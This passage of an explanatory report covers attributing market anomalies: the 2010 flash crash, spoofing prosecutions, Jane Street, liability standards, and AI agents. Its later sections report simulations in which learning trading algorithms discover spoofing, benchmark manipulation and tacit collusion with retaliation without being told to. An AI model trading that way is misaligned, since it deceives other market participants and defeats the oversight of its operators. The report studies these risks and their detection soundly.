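| Fundamental Buyers and Sellers | Traded at least 10 contracts and ended the day with a net position of at least 15% of their volume |
| Small Traders | Traded fewer than 10 contracts |
| Opportunistic Traders | Everyone else |

Kirilenko and colleagues chose the intermediaries based on trading on 3–5 May, so an account could not drop out of the group by behaving unusually during the crash. The thresholds are less reassuring, because the researchers say they are specific to this sample, and Yang and colleagues found that similar rules sorted accounts inconsistently from week to week. The rules also identify a style of trading without showing whether an account used software. However, separate research on order messages confirmed that the 16 accounts' category operated in milliseconds, so it is safe to assume that they did.

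The 16 accounts handled about a third of all trading before the crash and 29% on the day of the crash. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the Market Makers never held more than 1,500, while the mutual fund was selling 75,000. Intermediaries with holdings this small could pass contracts along to other buyers but could not absorb the sale themselves.

The researchers then compared second-by-second changes in each group's holdings with changes in price. Market Makers tended to buy as the price fell, while High Frequency Traders tended to sell. This relationship changed for Market Makers during the crash, but it did not change significantly for High Frequency Traders while the price was falling. In the published article, they conclude that the fastest traders mostly traded as usual.

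An earlier version, *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), went further and concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses to the selling made it worse. Both conclusions can be true, because a program that always sells into a falling market can deepen a crash without changing its behaviour. The published article includes figures consistent with this. On the three ordinary days, High Frequency Traders did 34% of the selling that filled other traders' bids, but 55% of it in the last 100 contracts before the best bid fell. The pattern on 6 May was similar. High Frequency Traders may have pushed the price down, or they may only have been good at predicting when it would fall. Kirilenko and colleagues avoid drawing causal conclusions from their comparison of holdings and prices.

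### Did the order flow give a warning?

Another group of researchers thought the danger had been visible in advance. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010), in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*, proposed a measure called VPIN, for Volume-Synchronized Probability of Informed Trading. It divides trading into buckets that each contain the same number of contracts, and estimates how many contracts in each bucket came from eager buyers (B) and how many from eager sellers (S):

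VPIN = average of |B − S| ÷ (B + S) over recent buckets

A bucket with 7,000 contracts from buyers and 3,000 from sellers scores 0.4. Persistently one-sided trading suggests that some traders know something the market makers do not, and market makers that keep losing to such traders may withdraw from the market. Easley and colleagues reported that the measure rose in the hours and days before the crash.

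Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, found instead that VPIN reached its record after the crash and was a poor predictor of short-term volatility. They developed the objection further in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (2013). VPIN is correlated with trading volume and volatility by construction, so it will often be high in a turbulent market. Once they controlled for current volume and volatility, VPIN did not improve predictions of volatility.

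Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014), who invented VPIN, rejected this criticism in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*. They replied that their critics had attacked "a methodology we do not advocate", and that independent research supported the measure. Both sides agree that details of implementation matter. But Andersen and Bondarenko were right to ask whether VPIN added anything to volume and volatility as a warning, since both were already visibly high on 6 May.

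The dispute matters less for attribution, because VPIN measures the trading of the whole market and cannot identify anyone even if it works perfectly. Mathematical Investor's *Lessons from the “Flash Crash” regulatory fiasco* (2015), which supports VPIN's inventors, notes that they had no access to the confidential field showing who entered each order. VPIN and the CFTC economists' classification also both relied on completed trades, so a trader who placed thousands of orders and cancelled them would barely show up in either.

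### Navinder Sarao

Navinder Singh Sarao, one such trader, traded E-mini futures from his parents' house in Hounslow, west London, with a program called NAVTrader. The National reports that he designed it himself, while the trade association FIA (2015) describes the software in the charges as a modified version of a commercial product. He also entered some orders by hand.

According to the criminal complaint, the program most commonly placed 600 contracts at each of four prices, from the fourth to the seventh level on the sell side of the book. This added 2,400 contracts of apparent selling interest, close enough to the current price for others to see but too far away for anyone to be likely to trade with it. Account X, in the earlier surveillance example, used the same technique in the opposite direction. International Business Times reports that Sarao allegedly entered more than 32,000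 sell orders on the day of the crash. elEconomista's *UK speed trader arrested over role in 2010 flash crash* reports that regulators put his net profit that day at $879,018.

British police arrested Sarao in April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, on a complaint that American prosecutors had filed under seal in February (SEC Actions' *DOJ Charges A Futures Trader With Contributing To The Flash Crash* (2015)). The delay is surprising because every E-mini order carried an ID for the person responsible, which made his orders easy to find. According to the brokerage Themis Trading, CME had noticed him as early as 2009 and written to his broker. On 25 May 2010, less than three weeks after the crash, Sarao emailed the broker to say he had called the exchange and told it to "kiss my ass".

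James Moser, the CFTC's acting chief economist in May 2010, said of the official inquiry that "we didn't look for any sort of spoofing activity", in an interview quoted by Themis Trading. Andrei Kirilenko, a former chief economist of the agency, told Bloomberg that the regulators had based their study of these futures primarily on completed transactions. The agency had never worked through CME's order book before, and staff often had to phone the exchange for help understanding it.

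This seems to conflict with Berman's account, in which the CFTC analysed the full order book. Both can be right, since the staff could add up all the waiting orders to measure the shortage of buyers without identifying who placed them. A whistleblower's analysis eventually led the authorities to Sarao. They then hired a consulting firm and a professor, and took more than two years to assemble the charges.

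Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016. He had faced 22 counts with a combined maximum sentence of 380 years, but in January 2020 Judge Virginia Kendall sentenced him to a year of home detention and the four months he had already spent in a London jail. Prosecutors had asked her for leniency because of his "extraordinary cooperation" (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020). He had shown investigators home videos of his screen and taught them to recognise cheating in an order book, and the government used what it learned to reprogram its detection software (BloombergQuint, *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*).

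The case therefore established which account was involved, who controlled it, what kind of program he used and that he was responsible for spoofing. It did not establish whether he caused the crash, because neither offence requires proof of that.

### Would it have happened without Sarao?

The government's expert, Terrence Hendershott, argued that large imbalances deep in the order book, like those Sarao created, significantly affected later prices. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) tested this with E-mini order book data bought from CME.

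The data showed a heavy excess of sell orders before the crash. The excess was concentrated at the fifth price level and beyond, roughly where the complaint said Sarao placed his orders, while the first four levels looked fairly balanced. But several days in late April and early May had similar imbalances without a crash.

To estimate the effect on prices, they measured how the price moved in the five seconds after a change in the imbalance, using data from 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011. Adding 2,400 contracts at Sarao's usual levels lowered the price by at most 0.0135 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). A more elaborate model, which followed the effect for about two minutes, gave no more than 0.02 basis points. The E-mini lost about 500 basis points in the crash, 25,000 times the larger estimate. The effect of the 2,400 contracts became weaker or statistically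 insignificant when they left out the day of the crash. This could happen if Sarao was very active on a day when the market fell for other reasons.

Aldrich and colleagues concluded that the crash would probably have happened without him, and that the mutual fund's sale in an unsettled market was enough to explain it. They also built a simulation in which a large sale could produce a flash crash without any news. The simulation shows that the official explanation is possible, which is roughly what Varma had asked for, but not that it is correct.

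The estimate for Sarao is strong evidence that his orders had little effect in normal conditions, but weaker evidence about 2:45 p.m. on 6 May. The method assumes that the same orders have the same effect whether the book contains 100,000 contracts of buy orders or 1,000, but even a little pressure on the price might matter when the book is nearly empty. Some programs may also have monitored the deeper levels of the book and stopped buying because of the orders there. Aldrich and colleagues accept that nobody can disprove this after the event, because outsiders do not have the programs' code.

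Traders were sceptical too. One told Reuters on the day of the arrest that a few people might have stopped bidding because they thought there was a big seller, but that it "sounds absurd" to think every system did so. Sarao's orders probably had a minor influence at most. Aldrich and colleagues argue that even if the orders were a but-for cause, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen the result, which matters a great deal for responsibility.

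The same study raised a possible cause that involves no trader. Reports of trades in SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, reached the public data feed with a growing delay that began at about the same time as the crash. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed started labeling the trades as late, and the recovery began soon afterwards. The delay may have frightened traders, or heavy trading may have caused the delay. Regulators had dismissed data delays as a primary cause, partly because the large firms they interviewed got prices directly from the exchanges. Varma complained that nobody had interviewed the retail investors who relied on the slower feed.

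### A mistyped order and a crash without a culprit

The but-for test is much easier to apply when one firm's mistake is large and its records are complete. On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. He entered 58 million in the quantity field instead of the value field, which created an order worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to an execution algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. Nordic markets fell hardest, with Stockholm's main index briefly down about 8%. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024.

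Here the program executed the order as entered, so a record that identified only the execution algorithm would have pointed to the wrong part of the process. The EU's separate fields for decision and execution are meant to prevent this. Many British traders were away for a public holiday, so a shortage of buyers probably deepened the fall, as in 2010. But nobody seriously disputes that the crash would not have happened without the mistyped order.

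On 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds dropped by about 0.16 percentage points and rebounded within 12 minutes, with no obvious news to explain it. A joint report by US agencies in 2015 had detailed trading records for the main markets but found no single cause. Kirilenko and colleagues note that it classified accounts by the kind of organisation that owned them, such as a bank or a trading firm, rather than by how they traded. Either method can show which groups were buying and selling as the price moved, but not identify a single culprit if many traders each contributed a little. Removing any one of those traders might have changed almost nothing.

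AI agents would make even the Citigroup case harder to reconstruct. The trader filled in a form, so investigators could see what number he typed and in which field. If he had told an agent to "sell 58 million of the basket", the agent would have had to decide whether he meant dollars or shares, and both his wording and its interpretation could be at fault. Rerunning the agent once would not be enough to establish the cause, because a model may choose differently in the same situation, as Barton and colleagues found. An investigator might have to repeat the instruction hundreds of times, with the same model version and market data, and report that the agent misread it in, say, 12% of the runs.

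## Proving that a program was used to manipulate prices

The Citigroup trader had made a mistake, and nobody accused him of manipulation. Other orders are harder to judge, because whether they broke the law can depend on why someone placed them. A court cannot question a program about its motives, so prosecutors look at who commissioned it, what they asked for and what they said while it ran. This is mainly evidence about responsibility, the fifth attribution question. It has worked well against people who told a programmer or a colleague what they were doing, but it would work much less well against the owner of a learning algorithm that nobody had told to mislead anyone.

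### Michael Coscia's decoys

In 2015 Michael Coscia, a futures trader, became the first person convicted of spoofing by an American jury. Congress had made spoofing a crime five years earlier. Ripple (2017) explained the evidence in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, the federal appeals court opinion that upheld the conviction.

Coscia had commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, and began using them in August 2011. For about ten weeks they placed small genuine orders, sometimes for only five contracts, along with much larger decoys, much as account X did in the earlier surveillance example. After each small order was filled, they repeated the process in the opposite direction to close the position at a profit. One round trip in copper futures took about two-thirds of a second. The programs did this tens of thousands of times, placing more than 450,000 large orders and earning Coscia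 $1.4 million.

Cancellations alone would have proved little, since Coscia's lawyers could point out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. The prosecution compared his large orders with his own small ones and with other firms' orders:

| Measure | Coscia's large orders | Comparison |
|:---|---:|:---|
| Share filled at CME | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Share filled at the Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | About 52% of his small orders |
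| Share left open for more than a second | 0.57% | 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders |

At CME, Coscia's small orders were about 445 times as likely to trade as his large ones. This is much stronger evidence than a high cancellation rate, because a market maker that cancels 98% of its orders, whatever their size, would show no such gap. A compliance director at the Intercontinental Exchange testified that traders normally use orders of roughly one size, with one cancellation rate. Of the traders he had looked at from that period, only Coscia had two order sizes with two different cancellation rates.

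Jeremiah Park, who wrote the programs, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and that the large orders were there to "pump" the market. The programs cancelled a large order as soon as another trader filled part of it, once the small order was complete, or after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds. A trader who hoped to fill the large orders would have little reason to cancel them as soon as they began to fill. When the CFTC asked Coscia why only the large orders had this protection, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he said that the large orders carried more risk.

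### Why the conviction stood

To be guilty of spoofing, a trader must already intend to cancel an order when placing it. Coscia argued that this standard could not distinguish him from traders who use legal conditional orders. The exchange cancels a fill-or-kill order, for example, unless it can execute the whole order immediately. Ripple replied that people place such orders hoping to trade if the condition is met, whereas Coscia used his large orders to move the price and never wanted them to trade.

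The appeals court had to decide only whether a rational jury could have found Coscia's intent proved. Ripple held that the evidence as a whole easily allowed that finding, although no single item necessarily established intent. The three-year prison sentence stood, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2018.

The fill rates and cancellation rules would have made a strong case even without Park, but his testimony made the innocent explanations much harder to believe. JD Supra observed that the decision gives little guidance on traders whose strategies are unusual but who left no similar evidence of designing them to shift prices. That gap matters for learning algorithms because their developers may never have written a cancellation rule or described a decoy to anyone, so an investigator would have little beyond statistics on the orders.

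### A programmer on trial

Park was a witness, but prosecutors charged another programmer, Jitesh Thakkar, with helping a customer spoof. The customer was Navinder Sarao, the trader charged over the 2010 flash crash, and Thakkar's company had developed software for him. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy during the trial because there was no evidence of an agreement between the two men, according to Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019). The jury deadlocked on the two remaining counts, with ten of the twelve jurors reportedly favouring acquittal, and in April 2019 the government decided not to retry him.

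The two sides disagreed about whether Thakkar knew that Sarao would use the software to manipulate the market, as Perkins Coie explained. The software's functions could not settle this, since honest traders also want to cancel orders quickly. The jury deadlocked, so the case sets no precedent, but it suggests how hard it would be to convict the provider of a general-purpose AI model. Thakkar's company built software for a particular customer whose requests he could read, whereas a model provider may have millions of customers, and most of what they ask for has nothing to do with trading.

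### Chat messages at JPMorgan

Gregg Smith and Michael Nowak entered their precious-metals futures orders at JPMorgan by hand, so prosecutors had no code to use as evidence of what the traders had planned. *United States v. Gregg Smith* (Kirsch, 2025) describes how prosecutors proved intent without it.

The analysis began with 100 trading episodes. Other traders filled 0.18% of the contracts in Smith's suspected decoys and 79% of those in his genuine orders. For Nowak, the figures were 0.22% and 90%. Choosing episodes because they look suspicious tends to produce extreme percentages, but a finance expert testified that the traders' broader activity showed the same pattern. The percentages are very similar to Coscia's, although in this case people chose every order. A large gap in fill rates is therefore evidence of spoofing, but it doesn't show that a program was used.

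Smith and Nowak hardly disputed the pattern but argued that it was consistent with innocent trading, so what they had said about their orders became important evidence. Three former colleagues who had admitted spoofing testified against them. One recalled Smith explaining that "size moves the market" and complaining when somebody traded with an order he had meant to cancel. Another said that Nowak had coached him before a compliance review to say that they had intended to trade every order. Cooperating witnesses often hope for lighter sentences, so the traders' chat messages were a valuable check on their testimony. Prosecutors matched messages about orders the traders wanted to fill with data showing that the traders had placed large orders on the other side and quickly cancelled them.

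On appeal, Smith and Nowak argued that they had meant to cancel the large orders only if the genuine ones traded first, and that such a conditional plan was not spoofing. Kirsch rejected this argument, writing that waiting for the genuine order to trade is "the whole point of spoofing". The trial judge had also told the jury that to convict, it must find an unconditional purpose to cancel, and the jury had convicted them.

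Even so, the jury had said after a week of deliberation that it was deadlocked, and it convicted the two men only after the judge gave it further instructions. It acquitted them of conspiracy. Banking Dive reported that the jury also acquitted Jeffrey Ruffo, a salesman on the same desk, and rejected a racketeering charge against all three. Smith received two years in prison and a $50,000 fine, according to the Department of Justice's *Former J.P. Morgan Precious Metals Traders Sentenced to Prison*. In August 2025 the appeals court upheld both men's convictions and that of Christopher Jordan, a former colleague who had told the FBI that he spoofed partly "to outperform the algorithms". The CFTC's separate civil case ended that December with consent judgments that require Smith to pay another $200,000 (FX News Group's *CFTC lawsuit against former JPMorgan traders comes to an end*). The bank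 had agreed to pay $920 million in 2020.

### Jane Street: manipulation or arbitrage?

India's case against the American trading firm Jane Street relies much more on the trades themselves. Both sides agree on who made the trades but disagree about their purpose and their effect on prices.

SEBI's main example is 17 January 2024, when weekly options on the Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares, were about to expire. That morning Jane Street bought bank shares and futures worth ₹43.7 billion, according to Legal 500. SEBI alleges that this pushed the index up while the firm built an options position that would profit from a fall. The firm then sold the shares and futures, and the index fell. The firm lost ₹616 million on those trades (National Herald's *Jane Street manipulated markets through complex trades on expiry days*), but SEBI calculated that it made more than ₹7 billion on the options.

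The relative size of the markets makes the theory plausible. The interim order, reproduced in the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), estimates that trading in Bank Nifty options that day was worth 353 times as much as trading in the 12 shares, after adjusting for the options' sensitivity to the index. A trader who could move the share prices might lose money on the shares and make far more on the options.

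Jane Street has described its trading as basic index arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling its equivalent where it is expensive. Suppose share prices put the index at 100 while option prices imply 101. An arbitrageur buys the shares and uses options to sell the index at 101. If the index then drops to 98, the shares lose two points and the options gain three, for a profit of one point whatever caused the drop. An honest arbitrageur would therefore also sometimes report a loss on shares and a larger gain on options.

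Comparing the sizes of the two positions is a better test. In a pure arbitrage they should roughly match, but SEBI calculated that the options position was about seven times as large as the position in shares and futures. Holding a larger options position is not illegal, and the excess might have been an ordinary bet that bank shares would fall. But arbitrage doesn't explain the excess, so the firm needs another explanation for buying so many bank shares while betting on their decline.

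The firm also disputes causation. Its lawyer told India's Securities Appellate Tribunal that the bank shares rose or fell regardless of its trading, and that they rose when it was selling (Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026)). Testing this but-for argument would require the full sequence of orders, as in the reconstruction of the 2010 crash, because a price can rise during a large sale if others are buying more.

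SEBI's case also concerns what the firm knew. In February 2025 the exchange, on SEBI's instructions, warned Jane Street to avoid certain trading patterns and very large positions. SEBI says the firm was still running very large options positions in May. The warning can't show why anyone traded in January 2024, but it makes it harder for the firm to plead ignorance about later trades.

After the interim order of 3 July 2025, Jane Street deposited the alleged unlawful gains of ₹48.4 billion, about $503 million, in escrow. SEBI then lifted the ban on the firm's trading, but the firm had not resumed trading in India by October 2026. In September it told the tribunal that surveillance reports by the exchange and SEBI had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026). SEBI responded in October that the firm had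 enough material and should explain its trades (Business Standard, *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*, 2026).

Jane Street wants order logs with times, prices, quantities and counterparties. SEBI says it redacted the counterparties because it does not allege collusion with them. On 21 October, more than 15 months after the interim order, the tribunal reserved its decision on access to these records, and SEBI said the matter was still at the investigative stage (Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026)).

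### Intent in America, effects in Europe

The American spoofing cases turned on what a person intended. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation also prohibits orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. A regulator can impose a fine under this rule without proving that anyone meant to mislead. Other rules fall between the two, and they would treat a program that had learned to spoof very differently:

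| Rule | What the authorities must prove | If nobody told the program to mislead |
|:---|:---|:---|
| US ban on spoofing | Intention to cancel when placing the order | They need a person who knew about the pattern and wanted it |
| US ban on manipulative schemes (CFTC Rule 180.1) | A deceptive scheme, used intentionally or recklessly | Ignoring an obvious risk may be enough |
| EU Market Abuse Regulation | A misleading signal, or a likely one | The orders themselves may be enough |
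| EU directive on criminal penalties | Intention, at least for serious cases | They need a person, as in the United States |

The CFTC has said in its guidance that recklessness is not enough to prove spoofing. An American prosecutor would therefore have to find someone at the firm who had the necessary intent. The developer may have chosen a reward knowing that decoy orders were the easiest way to earn it, or a supervisor may have recognised the pattern in test results and put the program into use anyway. The date when an employee understood the pattern could be crucial, because the firm could hardly claim that later orders surprised it. Even then, a defence lawyer could argue that knowing what a program does is different from intending it.

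European regulators have an easier task, but they still have to show that the signal was misleading. A market maker that bids for 3,000 shares and cancels when the price changes has sent a genuine signal if it would have bought the shares before cancelling. To tell the difference, a regulator would probably start with the same comparison of fill rates that the American juries saw. A trader can defend an order by showing a legitimate reason for it, but the order must also conform to a market practice that the regulator has formally accepted, and regulators have accepted very few.

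Coscia faced both approaches. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined him about $900,000 in 2013 for his trading on the Intercontinental Exchange, under rules then based on an earlier EU law. The regulator concluded that he had acted deliberately, which made the case more serious, but the rules prohibited orders that gave a misleading impression whatever the reason for them. Indian rules also define fraud broadly, to include inducing others to trade "whether in a deceitful manner or not", so SEBI may not need the kind of proof used to convict Smith and Nowak.

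An effects-based rule allows action against a learned strategy, but it also covers more honest mistakes. This is tolerable when the penalty is a fine or the return of profits. It would be much harder to justify sending someone to prison because a program had learned to place misleading orders without their knowledge.

### Programs that learn to manipulate

A simulation shows that a trading program could learn to spoof without being instructed to mislead other traders. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) built an artificial market with many simulated traders, including one he programmed to spoof, and used that trader's orders to train a model to detect spoofing sequences. He then replaced the spoofer with a learning algorithm rewarded only for profit, which found that spoofing was its best strategy.

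Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023) studied a market maker in *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*. A market maker wants to earn money from trading without accumulating too many shares, so in outline its algorithm learns to maximise:

Reward = trading profit − penalty for holding too much

If other traders respond to an imbalance in the order book, an order that creates one can raise the reward, and training will favour it, even though this expression contains no term for decoys or for what other traders believe. The algorithm in the model manipulated the book more often when the market maker was more tolerant of risky holdings. Some of its manipulative orders could be filled at a profit, and the researchers treat spoofing as the special case in which the market maker would prefer that the orders not be filled. They also found that two such algorithms could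 learn to coordinate their manipulation.

A third simulation resembles SEBI's allegation against Jane Street. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2023) simulates a trader with an outside holding whose value depends on a benchmark, a reference price calculated from trades in the market. The trader's algorithm learned to sacrifice trading profit to move the benchmark, because the outside holding gained more than the trading lost. If the researchers had rewarded only profit within the market, training would have discouraged those losses. A firm that trains one program on the combined profit from shares and options should therefore watch for this behaviour more closely than a firm that trades only shares.

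The conditions in all three studies differ from those in real trading. Spoofing is profitable in a simulation only if some of the simulated traders react to the order book, and the researcher decides how many do. A learning algorithm can also make thousands of bad trades in a simulator without consequence, whereas in a real market it would lose money, its targets might stop reacting to decoys, and a surveillance team might notice. Cartea and colleagues partly addressed these differences by checking their conditions against Nasdaq order book data, and concluded that real markets were conducive to learning manipulation. Their finding gives firms a reason to test their algorithms, but it does not show that any algorithm in use has learned to manipulate a market.

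Byrd also tried a remedy. He used the recogniser to lower the reward for sequences that looked like spoofing:

Adjusted reward = profit − penalty × recogniser's spoofing score

The algorithm then avoided spoofing and remained profitable, although it earned less than before. The method depends on how well the recogniser works, because training could also lead the algorithm to place manipulative orders that the recogniser misses. Even so, investigators can look at a firm's training files, which should show what the firm rewarded, whether it penalised manipulation, and what its tests found before the program started trading.

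### Three ways to hold a firm liable

Even if nobody intended a manipulative strategy, the firm can be liable for how it supervised the program, for ignoring a risk, or simply for what the program did.

Under a negligent supervision standard, a firm would be liable if it failed to test and monitor the program with reasonable care. Regulators already use a similar standard. British authorities, for example, fined Citigroup for weak controls without alleging that it had meant to move the market. But reasonable care is hard to define for a program whose developers cannot predict its behaviour. Yadav (2016), in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets*, argues that negligence, intent and strict liability all fit algorithmic trading poorly. The objection is weaker for spoofing than for sudden malfunctions, because a firm can monitor the program's orders without understanding the program. If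 40% of the program's small orders trade on the first day and almost none of its large ones do, the firm has a reason to stop it.

Recklessness is a higher standard, met when a firm disregards an obvious danger. It fits existing American law on manipulative schemes and spares firms that made an honest mistake. But it could reward ignorance, since a firm that never examines its program's orders can say it saw no danger. That excuse is becoming less convincing from professional firms as researchers and regulators publish warnings that programs can learn to manipulate prices, though it is still quite convincing from a retail customer who asked an agent to get a good price for 200 shares.

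Strict liability would make the firm pay for misleading orders however careful it had been. Investigators would not need to establish anyone's state of mind, and firms would have an incentive to keep improving their controls or to stop using programs they couldn't control. However, it could punish ordinary market making, since Fabre and Challet's results suggest that many large orders could mislead other traders regardless of why they were placed. If each large order carried a risk of heavy damages, market makers might offer fewer shares or charge wider spreads. Limiting the payment to the profit from the misleading orders would reduce this problem but weaken the deterrent, because a firm that was caught would lose only what it had gained.

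*The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) proposes relaxing the requirement to prove intent when a firm lets an opaque system act autonomously, and keeping it when people supervise the system or can understand its decisions. Bathaee rejects strict liability for every AI system, partly because large companies could bear the cost more easily than small ones. His approach would give firms a reason to keep people involved, but some might add a nominal supervisor who approves everything. A court would have to examine what the supervisor could see and how often they intervened.

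For trading, the most workable combination is probably an effects-based rule for fines and the return of profits, a duty of supervision for firms, and a requirement to prove intent for prison sentences. Europe already has most of this. The United States has these elements too, but its best-known anti-spoofing rule is the worst fit for learned behaviour.

### Software from another company

A firm might respond that it did not train the program and cannot see inside it. ESMA still holds the firm fully responsible, and the EU's technical standard requires the firm to have enough knowledge and documentation of third-party software to meet its obligations.

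A small firm that buys software from a large vendor still chooses the product, can turn it off and receives the profit, though holding it responsible can seem unfair when the vendor has far more expertise. Before it starts trading, the firm can also negotiate with the vendor for test results, access to logs and compensation. If the vendor refuses to provide enough information for the firm to comply, the firm should not use the software.

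The rule makes clear who is responsible, but it may not help regulators fix the underlying fault. If 50 firms use a product that has learned the same misleading strategy, each is responsible for its own orders, and a regulator could bring 50 cases without correcting the vendor's model. The vendor might owe its customers compensation under their contracts. But to convict its staff of assisting in spoofing, prosecutors would have to prove what the developers knew about how customers would use the product, the issue on which their case against Thakkar failed.

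ESMA's position applies to investment firms, not to retail customers such as a dentist who trades with an AI agent. But the ban on misleading orders applies to everyone, so a European regulator could in principle fine the dentist for a pattern that neither she nor the model's developer intended. It would make more sense to start with the broker, which must monitor its customers' orders for manipulation and is much better placed to recognise it.

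## Anomalies produced by several agents together

A regulator that starts with the dentist's broker may find that 300 of the broker's other customers sold the same share in the same minute, all through AI agents. Each order was too small to affect the price much, but together they lowered it by 10%. The broker's records would show which accounts sold, but not why the agents acted alike. Cause, the fourth attribution question, is also harder to establish, because the price would have fallen about as far even if any one of the 300 had not sold.

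### Four reasons for trading alike

Similar trading has at least four possible explanations:

- An agreement: the people behind the accounts arranged to trade together.
- Learned collusion: each program found in training that it earns more when it doesn't compete hard, although nobody communicated.
- Shared models or data: the agents rely on the same language model or data feed, so they tend to reach the same answer.
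- News: the traders decided separately, but they all had the same good reason to sell.

The order book may look the same in all four cases, so telling them apart usually requires other evidence:

| Explanations to separate | Observation that would help |
|:---|:---|
| Agreement or learned collusion | Messages between the owners, or instructions to hold back, suggest an agreement. Training records in which restraint appears without such instructions suggest learning |
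| Agreement or shared model | With a shared model, strangers who use it trade the same way, and a customer who switches models stops doing so |
| Agreement or news | Matching trades before the news came out, or when there was none, suggest an agreement |
| Learned collusion or shared model | Make one agent trade harder in a test market. Colluding agents may retaliate, while agents that merely give the same answers have no reason to |
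| Learned collusion or news | Colluding programs respond less to news than competing ones would, and hiding past prices from them may end the restraint |
| Shared model or news | Give the same news to other models and to people. If they sell too, the news is a sufficient explanation |

Outsiders can check the timing of news, but most of the other tests require access to the programs or their owners. More than one explanation can also apply to the same anomaly. A profit warning might be a good reason to sell, while a shared model makes 300 agents sell within a minute instead of over an afternoon. The price then fell because of the news, but much of its speed was due to the model.

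### Two programs that learned to hold back

The most detailed evidence of learned collusion in trading comes from a simulation in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025). In each period, two speculators trade a new asset, and both know what it will be worth at the end of the period. They trade against noise traders, who buy and sell at random, and investors who ignore news and buy when the price is below its long-run average. A market maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders.

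The speculators' problem is that each one's buying raises the price for both. Suppose the asset is worth $12 more than usual and every share they buy raises the price by one cent. The model's formulas then give these results for three pairs of orders:

| | Shares bought | Price rise | Profit |
|:---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Both compete | 400 each | $8.00 | $1,600 each |
| Both act as a cartel | 300 each | $6.00 | $1,800 each |
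| One breaks ranks | 450 and 300 | $7.50 | $2,025 and $1,350 |

Both agents do better when both buy less, but each can gain in the short run by buying more. People usually need an agreement to keep their buying low, so the researchers wanted to know whether learning algorithms would do so without one.

They used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each algorithm keeps a table with an estimated value for every order size in every situation, defined here by the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. After each trade it updates one entry:

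New estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

The two algorithms could not send each other messages. The learning rate α was 0.01, so each trade changed an estimate only slightly. The discount factor ρ was 0.95, which made future profits nearly as valuable as immediate ones. At first the algorithms chose many orders at random, then they gradually switched to the ones with the highest estimates.

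The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times and measured the result with an index:

Collusion index = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

With little noise trading, the index averaged about 0.75, and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. These figures are consistent because even a perfect cartel in the example above earns only 12.5% more than traders who compete.

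### Retaliation and bad lessons

The algorithms reached these profits in two ways, depending on how much noise trading there was. When there was little noise trading, the last price was a good guide to how aggressively the other speculator had traded. The algorithms learned to place small orders after a moderate price change and large orders after a big one, which in effect punished aggressive trading.

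Dou and colleagues confirmed this by forcing one trained algorithm to place a larger order for a single period. That algorithm earned more at the other's expense, but in the next period both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. When the researchers removed the last price from the algorithms' inputs, the index dropped to zero.

They also tried changing only the noise traders' orders. A change equal to 0.25% of a speculator's usual order had no effect on the algorithms' later trading. Changes of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led to aggressive trading of about the same intensity, which is consistent with the algorithms reacting to a threshold. An investigator who sees two programs suddenly start competing might look for the one that stopped cooperating first, even if an outsider's order triggered the competition.

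With a thousand times as much noise, neither algorithm could infer much about the other from the last price, and when one was forced to trade more aggressively, the other did not respond. They traded cautiously because of a flaw in how they learned. A large order sometimes lost a lot of money because noise traders happened to buy at the same time. The algorithm then gave that order size a low estimated value and stopped using it, so the estimate was never corrected. When a large order did unusually well, the algorithm kept using it until the estimate came back down. Over time, this bias led both algorithms to place small orders, which happened to be profitable for both.

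The researchers call the first route "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Average profits were almost identical in the two main experiments, at about 54 units per speculator, so an investigator could not tell from profits alone which had occurred. The forced deviation test distinguishes the two, but it requires working copies of the algorithms.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the researchers say there was none. The objection is fair in law, since competition authorities look for communication or shared intent. It also fits the second route, in which two badly trained programs simply trade too little. The first route is harder to dismiss as ordinary market behaviour, because each program's restraint depends on the other's retaliation.

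Shared models can make learned collusion easier. In the March 2025 version of the paper, Dou and colleagues say that using identical algorithms helps produce both kinds of collusion but is not necessary. They compare traders' reliance on similar foundation models to a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, in which competitors coordinate through a common supplier. The second and third explanations can therefore apply together.

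### From the simulation to real markets

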